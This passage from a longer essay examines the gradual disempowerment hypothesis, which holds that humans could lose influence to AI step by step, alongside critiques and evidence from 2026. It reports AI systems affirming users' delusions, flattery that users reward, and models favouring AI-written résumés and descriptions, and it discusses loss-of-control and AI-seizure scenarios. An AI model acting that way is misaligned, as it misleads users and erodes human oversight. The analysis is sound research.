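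Korean women also had advantages that another group facing selection may lack. Even in 1990, families had 300,000 girls, and women remained about half the population. Women could vote and earn money, and every couple making the choice included a woman, although a wife without a son could face pressure or mistreatment from her husband's family. Most importantly, parents had come to hope for a daughter near them in old age, so they could want girls without setting aside their own interests for the sake of women as a group.

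## The argument that humans could lose influence to AI step by step

Selection against girls ended in South Korea largely because parents came to want daughters for their own reasons. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis describes a change in the opposite direction, in which companies, governments and audiences have fewer and fewer reasons to rely on people. Kulveit and colleagues set it out in January 2025, and a version of their paper appeared that year at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

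Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden event, such as an AI system deceiving its developers and then seizing control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without one. They make six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting and buying, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labor and thought.
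3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

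The claim that humans lose influence as society depends on them less needs the most defense, because the argument relies on it to get from AI doing more of the work to human wishes counting for less.

### Voting, buying and being needed

Explicit control is anything people do deliberately to steer an institution, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or buying from its competitor. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. For example, a government that lets its schools decay will eventually run short of skilled workers to tax, even if no voter complains.

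Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment matters more than elections in keeping states responsive, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. Their hypothesis is hard to test because no economy has ever run without human labor, so they have to argue from partial cases, such as countries that depend on oil revenue.

The distinction explains why people could lose influence even if they keep the vote. They could retain every formal right they have now and still lose what makes them hard to ignore, such as the ability to stop work.

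### The economy

People both produce most of what the economy sells and buy most of it. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 percent of US gross domestic product and payments for labor at about 60 percent, a share they say has held for over a century. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas are paid to supply it, and she can afford it because someone pays for her work. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, most households lose their wages, which are their main source of spending power.

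Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people with the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person has to decide which calculation to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that judgment as well, in which case displaced workers would not have more sophisticated jobs to move into.

Employers have many reasons to replace workers with AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers also have to deal with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, few of which apply to software. Skilled workers could become scarce even before AI is good enough to replace them. If people expect AI to take over a job, students have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to train them. The resulting shortage then makes AI more attractive.

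Wages may give little warning. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the early stages could also look harmless because people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone, so the winners at first would still be people.

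Once AI can replace workers, strikes lose most of their power. Boycotts do too if human customers account for only a small part of a company's sales. People can also hinder a harmful industry today by refusing to work in it, but the industry could easily replace them with AI.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs and customs as well as art and media, and they describe it in evolutionary terms, with some ideas spreading from person to person better than others. Until now every idea has needed human carriers, which limited the harm it could do, because an ideology that destroyed its followers also destroyed its means of spreading. This limit is crude, and many harmful beliefs have survived it, but even this would disappear if AI systems could write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves.

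People would have understandable reasons to let AI take on this role. It produces songs and stories cheaply and fits them to individual tastes. It can also be more patient and affectionate than most people's friends. As more conversation passes through AI, anyone who refuses to use it misses more of what other people are talking about.

The paper's example of an idea that suits machines is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so descriptions of Sydney entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behavior in another company's model. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm. The example is also weak evidence for their hypothesis, because people did much of the spreading out of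 fascination with Sydney.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson criticizes the hypothesis and points out that people would still be the main audience for culture as long as they had most of the money. He also expects some self-correction, because people whose AI entertainment ruins their lives will visibly do badly and others will copy those who are flourishing. He does not consider this decisive, and it depends on people being able to tell who is flourishing and why.

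### The state

Governments depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and carry out the law as officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence led to more inclusive institutions. They see the same process in South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments had to educate their people to build their economies. Both countries became democracies about two generations later.

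AI could reduce each kind of dependence. If AI does most of the productive work, taxes will come mainly from the profits it generates. A police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an army drawn from the population may let a hated government fall, but automated forces offer neither protection. Laws that AI drafts and interprets might become too complicated for citizens to challenge without AI of their own. Governments would still be tempted to automate, because rival countries would be doing so too, and because AI officials would be cheap and unlikely to take bribes or build power bases.

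The closest existing example is the rentier state, a country whose government gets much of its income from sources such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens. People who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the loyalty of the few groups it needs, such as the army and the social elite. A government funded by AI profits would be in a similar position and might need even fewer people, since an oil-rich ruler still needs human soldiers and clerks.

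Rentier states show that a government can be less responsive to its citizens when it doesn't need their money, but this doesn't always happen. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and remains one. The blogger Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, shares the paper's pessimism but doubts that taxes matter so much, since many Americans pay no income tax and can still vote. He thinks ordinary people's influence depends more on their ability to rebel or stop working. If he is right, Norway is only partly reassuring, because it still needed its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials after it found oil.

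### Competition removes those who hold back

Kulveit and colleagues argue that less scrupulous competitors will eventually displace managers who understand all this and decide to keep people in charge. Suppose companies that keep people in charge have 90 percent of a market, and companies that leave everything to AI have the other 10 percent. If sales at the AI-run companies grow 20 percent a year faster than at the others, the human-run companies' share will fall to half the market in about 12 years and below 10 percent in 25, even if no manager changes her mind.

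The example assumes that removing people makes a company grow faster, which may not be true for some businesses, at least while customers prefer to deal with a person. It also assumes that no law requires every company to keep people in charge. Such a law could remove the advantage of replacing people within one country, but countries also compete with each other, and a country that passed the law might fall behind economically and militarily.

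Zvi thinks the paper should also have stated the assumption that owners will increasingly let AI systems act on their own, because supervision is slow and owners who insist on it will lose. For instance, an investor who approves every trade cannot keep up with one who checks the results once a month.

Davidson accepts that competition could push people out of daily decisions but does not see why it would take away what they own. He writes that he could compete by letting his AI systems make him as much money as possible without any oversight. This is a serious gap in the economic argument. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, and those owners are people. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems might effectively own themselves but say little about how this would happen. However, ownership is only secure if courts and governments enforce it, so the economic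 argument depends heavily on what happens to the state.

### How trouble spreads from one system to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let institutions check each other can also carry harmful influence. We usually expect governments to regulate markets and public opinion to restrain governments, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway both regulators and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same.

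Solving a problem in one area can create a problem in another. Suppose wages disappear and the government pays everyone an income out of taxes on AI. People could buy food again, but every household would depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Similarly, a state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control of the state would help against unresponsive officials, but it would make policy more vulnerable to whatever shapes voters' opinions.

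These examples show that such rescues have drawbacks, but not that they fail. Retired people in many democracies live largely on payments from the state, and politicians still court them because they vote. The connections between systems can also work in people's favor. People who still have money can fund campaigns and newspapers, and those who still have votes can use them to protect their money. The decline can reinforce itself only if several systems weaken at about the same time, before people can use any of them to repair the others. One reason to expect this, according to Kulveit and colleagues, is that the temptation to replace people exists in all of these systems at once.

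### A smaller share, or too little to live on

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People who are relatively disempowered may live well while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. Disempowerment is absolute when people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people control 90 of them. If output grows to 1,000 units and people's share falls to 20 percent, they have 200 units, which makes them more than twice as rich but leaves them directing only a fifth of the economy. If their share falls to 5 percent, they have 50 units and are poorer than before, even though output has grown tenfold. Rising prices could make them poorer still, because AI companies might outbid households for land and energy.

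Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment with the example of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate traditional work and share it more widely, but their cultures are marginal within the countries around them. Relative disempowerment is therefore mainly a loss of standing, and people could lose it even if their numbers and material support held steady or grew. Absolute disempowerment would take away material support as well, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could end in extinction.

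Under the hypothesis, the loss would also be permanent, which requires a separate argument. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating decisions to AI is permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way to take them back. A city that lets AI run its buses can return to human dispatchers if the council still has the authority to order it and somebody still knows how to do the job. On this view, the decline in training that Kulveit and colleagues predict matters a great deal because it would leave nobody able to take over again.

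### Four kinds of remedy

The first remedy the paper proposes is measurement. Governments could track AI's share of the economy separately from labor and capital, along with the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. Good measures will be hard to find. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decrease too subtly for people to notice until they have already given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and suggests that long-term studies or statistical forecasts might then catch it earlier.

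A more direct approach is to limit AI's influence. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict what AI may own. Governments could also tax AI revenue progressively and use the money to support people, for example by subsidizing human work in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule reduces profits, the more reason companies have to get around it, and a country that adopts strict rules alone may lose influence to countries that don't.

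*Gradual Disempowerment* also proposes strengthening human influence through faster, more representative democratic processes and AI delegates that could argue for an individual's interests at machine speed. It calls for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to preserve human values and agency in a society of both people and AI systems. This describes the problem more than a solution, and the paper states openly that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

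Some of the remedies conflict with the paper's own argument. Taxing AI to pay people an income, for example, would leave households dependent on a government that did not depend on them. Zvi reviews the remedies and finds most of them inadequate. He asks what good human oversight would do if the overseers could not understand the decisions and knew that arguing with the AI would probably get them replaced. He also expects that an AI system barred from owning property would easily find a person willing to hold it on the system's behalf.

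The AI delegates seem the most promising, because they would become more capable as other AI did. But if people could have such delegates, it is harder to see why people would lose influence in the first place.

### If AI served its users, why would they let this happen?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that gradual disempowerment is plausible if developers learn to make each AI system do what its user intends and can do so at little extra cost. An AI system that truly served its user would warn her that she was losing influence and help her do something about it. This challenges the most distinctive part of the hypothesis, which is Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people could lose control even if every AI system followed its instructions.

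David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, partly accepts this point. He describes gradual disempowerment as perhaps a subset or extension of the alignment problem, and agrees that AI agents loyal to one person or organization would at some point start working on the problem for those they serve.

Good advice to individuals may not be enough. A perfectly loyal adviser would have told each traveler to Ithaca that the railway was about to close and that buying one more ticket would not save it, so the traveler would still have taken the car. But a hundred loyal advisers could have arranged among themselves the prepaid pledges that Kahn imagined, at almost no cost to the travelers. AI that served its users well would therefore make collective problems easier to solve, though probably not all of them. For example, two countries might each have excellent advice and still not trust each other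 enough to slow down.

It also matters whom the AI serves. A company's AI system may faithfully pursue profits, and a tax office's may faithfully collect taxes, but the customers and citizens they affect are not their users. Kulveit and colleagues say that society can drift away from human interests even while each system follows its assigned local goals. Greenblatt's objection is therefore most convincing for people who own or command powerful AI, and less reassuring for someone whose assistant understands her situation perfectly but has nothing to bargain with on her behalf.

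Users may not want the warning, either. In trying to construct the strongest version of a hypothesis he doubts, Davidson imagines people gradually coming to prefer AI that plays down long-term risks. They ignore careful studies showing that their systems mislead them, and take warnings from others as attacks on their status. An AI system that went along with this would satisfy its users' preferences but leave them misinformed about those risks. Developers could build AI that told people the truth even when they didn't want to hear it, but in this scenario it would lose customers.

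Davidson expects that if AI is reliably loyal, a small number of people will end up with power. He estimates that perhaps dozens of people control the leading AI companies and governments, and he cannot see why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost control, especially with honest and extremely capable AI warning them. He guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe from misaligned AI are each about ten times more likely than a future in which the technical problem of alignment is solved but every human is still disempowered.

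This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose influence. It offers much less reassurance to people outside the small group, such as nurses and shopkeepers, who would lose about as much standing whether or not that group kept its power. Davidson says he finds the paper's mechanisms considerably more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while a few kept it.

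Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. If AI makes better decisions than people and pursues what people want, then people might get more of what they care about by delegating. That seems right for many decisions, as long as people can still change the arrangement when they dislike the results.

### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the hypothesis leaves out conflict. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the feedback that makes the trend worse, so in their account each loss of influence leads to another while the people losing it hardly organize or resist. He finds this implausible because technological upheaval has repeatedly provoked resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers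 destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become powerful enough to redirect AI development. A prediction of disempowerment could then prove false because people believed it and acted on it. He does not claim resistance would always succeed. Governments might suppress it and emerge stronger, and countries might go in quite different directions.

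Jedlička overstates his case somewhat. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice the trend and coordinate to stop it, and they propose remedies that include regulation and cultural norms to counter it. But they discuss resistance mostly to explain why it would fail. Companies could spend their growing profits on shaping policy and opinion, and AI-equipped security services could predict unrest and suppress it before it had any effect.

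These are the best replies in the paper, and they apply mainly to a late stage, when AI has already replaced many workers and police officers. Until then, people can still strike, vote and protest with some effect, so the outcome depends largely on whether strong resistance comes early enough. The Luddites are a discouraging precedent, since Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812 and textile mills kept mechanizing.

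Events in late 2026 give Jedlička's argument some support. On November 3, Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures to restrict data center construction in ten states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters sided against the data centers on 40 of them. In the statewide races in Texas, the Democrat who won the governorship had called for a moratorium on data centers until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). The state's new senator wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion.

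Probably few of these voters were thinking about humanity's long-term influence. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions land use and local control. But resistance can slow a trend whatever the motive. The complaint about electricity bills resembles a mild, early form of the competition for energy between AI and households that Kulveit and colleagues predict. They expected people to have trouble resisting this, yet here voters noticed the cost and reacted within a few years.

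The votes are weaker evidence about whether such resistance can work. A company that one town turns away can build in another, which may want the tax revenue. The same kind of competition puts a cautious company or country at a disadvantage. Statewide limits like those proposed in Texas would be harder to avoid, but they would not stop a local employer from replacing its staff with AI that runs on computers elsewhere. Zvi thinks restraining the use of AI would be much harder than pausing its development, since it would mean restraining every company and individual that stood to gain.

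The votes also don't test the reply that resistance stops being effective once people are no longer needed, because the voters still had plenty of leverage. A strike by workers whom their employer could already replace with AI would be a better test. Jedlička cites the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023, but the studios could not yet produce their shows without writers.

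## What people and firms have handed to AI so far

American employers have not replaced workers with AI on a large scale, but they have hired fewer young people for the jobs most exposed to it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) track this hiring through payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. Those records are the AI hypothesis's closest equivalent to Denmark's birth figures, since both count the combined result of many separate decisions.

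Payroll data measure jobs, but gradual disempowerment is mainly a claim about influence. A company can give work to AI while its managers go on making every decision. It can also delegate a decision to AI and take it back a week later. Evidence about AI may therefore show work done by machines, decisions delegated to them, or influence that people have lost, and it is easy to mistake work done by machines for lost influence.

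### Fewer beginners

The records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, and cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups, using GPT-4's ratings of how easily language models could automate each occupation's tasks.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 1,000 young workers in the exposed jobs at the start, there were about 890 at the end, 19 percent fewer than the 1,100 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest. In July 2025, the shortfall was 15 percent.

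Like the reduction percentage for Down syndrome births, this figure compares an actual number with an expected one. The expected number of jobs is much less certain than the expected number of births, because it assumes that without AI the exposed occupations would have grown as fast as the others.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 percent. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

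The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more; young workers left exposed jobs less often than before. A manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled doesn't have to tell anyone that a machine has replaced them, and the person who would have got the job never finds out. The whole workforce also changes slowly, much as a fall in Down syndrome births takes decades to reduce the number of adults with the condition. If firms keep hiring few beginners, they will eventually face the shortage of trained workers that Kulveit and colleagues predicted.

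The best reason to suspect that AI has reduced young workers' employment comes from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. People in some occupations mostly have Claude do tasks outright, while people in others use it to help them do the tasks. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where having Claude do the task was common. In an occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure, it grew about 10 percentage points less. Using Claude for help was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40 and had no clear link to young workers' employment.

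### How much of this is AI?

Some economists attribute the weak hiring to interest rates, which rose steeply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Others attribute it to remote work, which may make beginners harder to train, or to the schooling that students missed in the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for each factor in turn. Their comparison uses a slightly different sample, of firms that ADP has followed since 2018.

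| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, as the same economists had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). Adjusting for education halves it, and after all three adjustments the remaining gap could be due to chance.

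The education result is hard to interpret. If graduates had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller number is right. But language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so graduates' jobs may be exposed to AI because they require that knowledge. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

Frank and colleagues argued in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) that exposed jobs began to decline too early for generative AI to have caused it. The payroll data partly support them. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed early in the pandemic, then began to lose ground in mid-2020 and have since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, but a return to normal doesn't explain the other 17.

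Lambert and Schindler (2026) found in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and reduced hiring of juniors. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method as closely as they could to the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted that firms would hire fewer juniors. The disagreement may come from the difference in data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings.

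The 19 percent shortfall may not hold for the whole country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The smaller figure could be due to chance.

The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in the payrolls and 21 in the survey. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing faster than unexposed ones. Some young people may have found such work at employers outside the payroll sample, which over-represents large firms. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey also makes the comparison less reliable.

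An earlier Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found an even smaller effect. It linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had made no detectable difference to either, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than about 2 percent. But the data end in 2024 and mostly describe people who already had jobs, and the American decline is not in that group.

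It seems fairly safe to conclude that large American employers are hiring fewer beginners for office work. AI has probably contributed, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and nobody yet knows how much of the gap AI explains. Even if AI explained all of it, payroll data would show only that people were doing less of the work. The data can't show whether AI does what the missing beginners would have done, whether older colleagues do it with AI's help, or whether it goes undone.

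### From operating to supervising

A working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied more than 20 companies and reported its findings in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). The group found that workers were spending more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. It found no consistent change in the skills their jobs required.

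This evidence is about work, but it suggests that people have delegated some decisions too, since a supervisor normally steps in only when something looks wrong. How much control she keeps depends on whether she would notice a problem. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in August 2026 that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that prolonged automation may weaken the skills they need to judge those actions.

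An employer could test whether supervisors catch the AI's mistakes by adding known errors to the decisions they review and counting how many they catch. The rate at which they overrule the AI is not enough to tell. A supervisor who overrules one decision in 100 may be catching every mistake of a system that makes one in 100, or she may be missing nine of the ten mistakes made by a less accurate system.

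### A smaller share of income for employees

Employee compensation (wages and benefits) made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is all the income that people, companies and the government earn from production. If the trend holds, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half of it. The 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues cite is labor's share of gross domestic product, so the two numbers do not show a fall of ten points.

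Fortune (2026) reports that the compensation measure fell from 58 percent in 1980 to 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The Commerce Department revises its accounts every September, so part of the latest drop may be due to revisions. In an economy of about $33 trillion, each percentage point is worth about $330 billion a year.

Employees' share of total income can fall even as their pay rises. If compensation grows by 4 percent while total income grows by 6 percent, their share falls from 50 percent to about 49 percent.

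Much of the decline in labor's share of income happened too early for AI to explain it. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses a related measure that dropped in the 2000s and again after the pandemic. It also points out that labor's share falls whenever prices rise faster than wages, which can happen without new technology. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that the economist Gregory Daco thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI.

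In a November speech, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr listed three explanations from the research for the fall in labor's share of US national income: technology may reduce the demand for workers, a few companies may dominate more industries, and workers may have less bargaining power. He added that changes in how statisticians divide income between labor and capital account for only part of the fall. EconoTimes summarized the speech in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

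Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, objects that income not paid as wages doesn't necessarily go to shareholders. From early 2015 to early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68 percent. Rental income, which includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, grew by 92 percent, and taxes on production and imports grew by 87 percent. Corporate profits after tax grew by 113 percent, but dividends and interest grew by only 52 percent because companies kept most of the extra profit to invest.

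Long's figures are good evidence that the share of income lost from wages did not all go to dividends. But a shift from wages to retained profits still moves spending decisions from many people to few. Households decide how to spend wages, while a company's managers decide how to spend the profits it retains, even though those profits belong to its shareholders.

Still, those few are people, so the compensation figure fits Davidson's alternative, in which a small group keeps power, better than it fits a scenario in which everyone loses influence. Barr reported that the wealthiest tenth of American households hold nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth, while the bottom half hold about 2 percent.

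### What users hand over in conversation

What people hand over to AI in private is harder to see than employers' choices, which show up in payrolls. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, one Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest.

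The study calls people situationally disempowered to the extent that they believe false things, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Its example is a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs above the nature she cares about. She might also let it draft a public comment because she is short of time, even though the comment doesn't reflect her views.

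A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the ratings mostly concern the potential for such harm, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which applied to about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). In the worst cases, Claude agreed with users who believed that a conspiracy was following them or that they were prophets. Severe ratings for potential to distort value judgments and actions were rarer, but each applied to more than one in 10,000 conversations.

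Some users showed signs of actual harm. In about one conversation in 2,100, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in about one in 5,600, a user appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

These rates could be too low, since people who regret taking advice rarely return to tell the chatbot. They could also be too high, because the problem is so rare that wrongly flagging one in 2,000 ordinary conversations would produce about as many false cases as were reported. The researchers found that more than 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of human judgments on a four-level scale, which does not rule out an error rate that high.

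Around 8 percent of conversations with AI about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of all use. Some people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages 50 or 100 times in one conversation, and for advice on how many hours to wait before sending them.

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers do not claim to know why. The data come from conversations that users chose to rate, so the trend may partly reflect a change in who gives ratings. Users might also have come to trust the assistant with more personal matters.

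The most troubling result is that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. Developers use human approval to train their models, so a company could make its assistant more flattering without intending to. The researchers also tested a model trained to score how helpful, honest and harmless answers are, and it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. These results lend some support to Davidson's picture of people drifting toward AI that tells them what they want to hear, although users might have rated the same conversations differently a year later.

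The study measures delegated decisions better than payroll data can, but its definition of disempowerment differs from the one in the AI hypothesis. Under the study's definition, someone is not disempowered if she lets an assistant plan her whole life and the results suit her values, or if she sees her situation clearly and acts on her own values but has no power to change anything. Both kinds of disempowerment could occur together at work. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and their output reflects values that the people on them do not hold, culture could drift away from what humans want even while humans still approve every decision.

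### When AI does the choosing

People can also lose out when someone else hands a decision about them to AI. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose between two consumer products, academic papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently tended to pick the option described by a model, and this tendency was strongest for products.

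If the AI's descriptions were better, people should have preferred them too. Thirteen human research assistants were given the same choices and slightly preferred the AI's descriptions of papers and films, but much less strongly than the models did. That suggests the models are biased, though 13 people is a small comparison group, and these models are now several generations old. Kulveit was one of the study's researchers.

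In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) simulated recruitment for 24 occupations, with a language model screening the résumés. Applicants whose résumés were written by that same model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. If 10 in 100 self-written résumés were shortlisted, 12 to 16 in 100 of the model-written ones would be. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Simple changes to the screening cut the bias by more than half, so employers who know about it can reduce it.

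A bias like this would give each applicant a reason to let AI write their résumé, and the reason would grow stronger as more of their competitors did so. Once everyone did, the advantage would disappear, but no one could safely go back to writing their own. Such reinforcement is hard to find in prenatal screening. However, applicants without the right AI would be losing to other people.

Both experiments show what could happen if employers delegate these decisions, but not how many employers have done so or how often a person reads the résumés the model rejected.

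### Delegation is not yet lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to collect figures such as AI's share of major corporate decisions. These would be much better than payroll data, but they would still measure only delegation. EconoTimes notes that the proposal also leaves open what level should prompt action.

The amount of delegation can overstate the loss of influence. For example, a city might let AI run its buses but could easily go back to human dispatchers. It can also understate the loss. If an employer could replace its staff with AI but has not done so, neither payrolls nor a count of AI decisions would show any change, yet the staff would have much less bargaining power in their next pay negotiation. The hypothesis is largely about this kind of loss.

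To detect a loss of influence, researchers would have to look at what people get when they press their demands. They could compare strikes and pay settlements in occupations that AI can largely take over with those in occupations that it can't, before and after the technology arrived. If workers in the first group began to win less for the same effort, that would be evidence of this loss even if none of them had lost a job. Researchers could also check whether government policy follows public opinion less closely as the state comes to depend less on its citizens' work and taxes. No such study of AI appears to exist yet. Organizations could run a simpler test themselves by switching an AI system off for a week to see whether anyone still has the authority and skill to do without it.

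## How far the comparison holds

No published work appears to compare prenatal screening with gradual disempowerment. The comparison here draws on separate writings about disability and AI, and no expert on either subject has yet defended or criticized it.

Two writers come close to making this comparison. Just Tech's *Disabling Intelligences* discusses a book in which Williams argues that eugenic thinking shapes AI. The eugenics movement divided lives into worthy and unworthy ones, and Williams thinks the AI project does the same to minds. Williams is criticizing the values behind AI, but gradual disempowerment could happen even if those values were good. *The Blind Spot in AI Distribution Debates* compares access to AI with access for wheelchair users. A society that builds stairs everywhere has made a political choice, and one organized around AI might shut out people who don't have it.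 But those people would lose out because they lacked AI, whereas in gradual disempowerment people would lose out because others chose AI over them.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who chooses? | Who loses? | Who set the menu? | Does each choice make the next more likely? | Can the trend reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ithaca's railway | Travelers | The same travelers | Transport companies | Weakly | Not easily once the line closed |
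| Screening for Down syndrome | Prospective parents | People with the condition and their families, if a smaller community is a loss | Health ministries | Weakly, through expectations | Births within about a year, the adult population over decades |
| Polygenic embryo screening | IVF patients | Perhaps children who fall short of a score | Testing companies and regulators | Possibly, if people blame parents who decline | Yes, since few couples use it |
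| Decline of Auslan | Mostly hearing parents | Deaf adults, and deaf children who would have signed | Schools, doctors and governments | Yes, since a language needs other users | With difficulty |
| Selection against girls in South Korea | Couples | Women as a group, and later men who wanted wives | Doctors and the government | No clear sign of it | Yes, in under two decades |
| AI in place of people (predicted) | Employers, officials and users | Workers and citizens, and eventually perhaps the choosers | AI companies and governments | Yes, through competition | Probably early on, perhaps not later |

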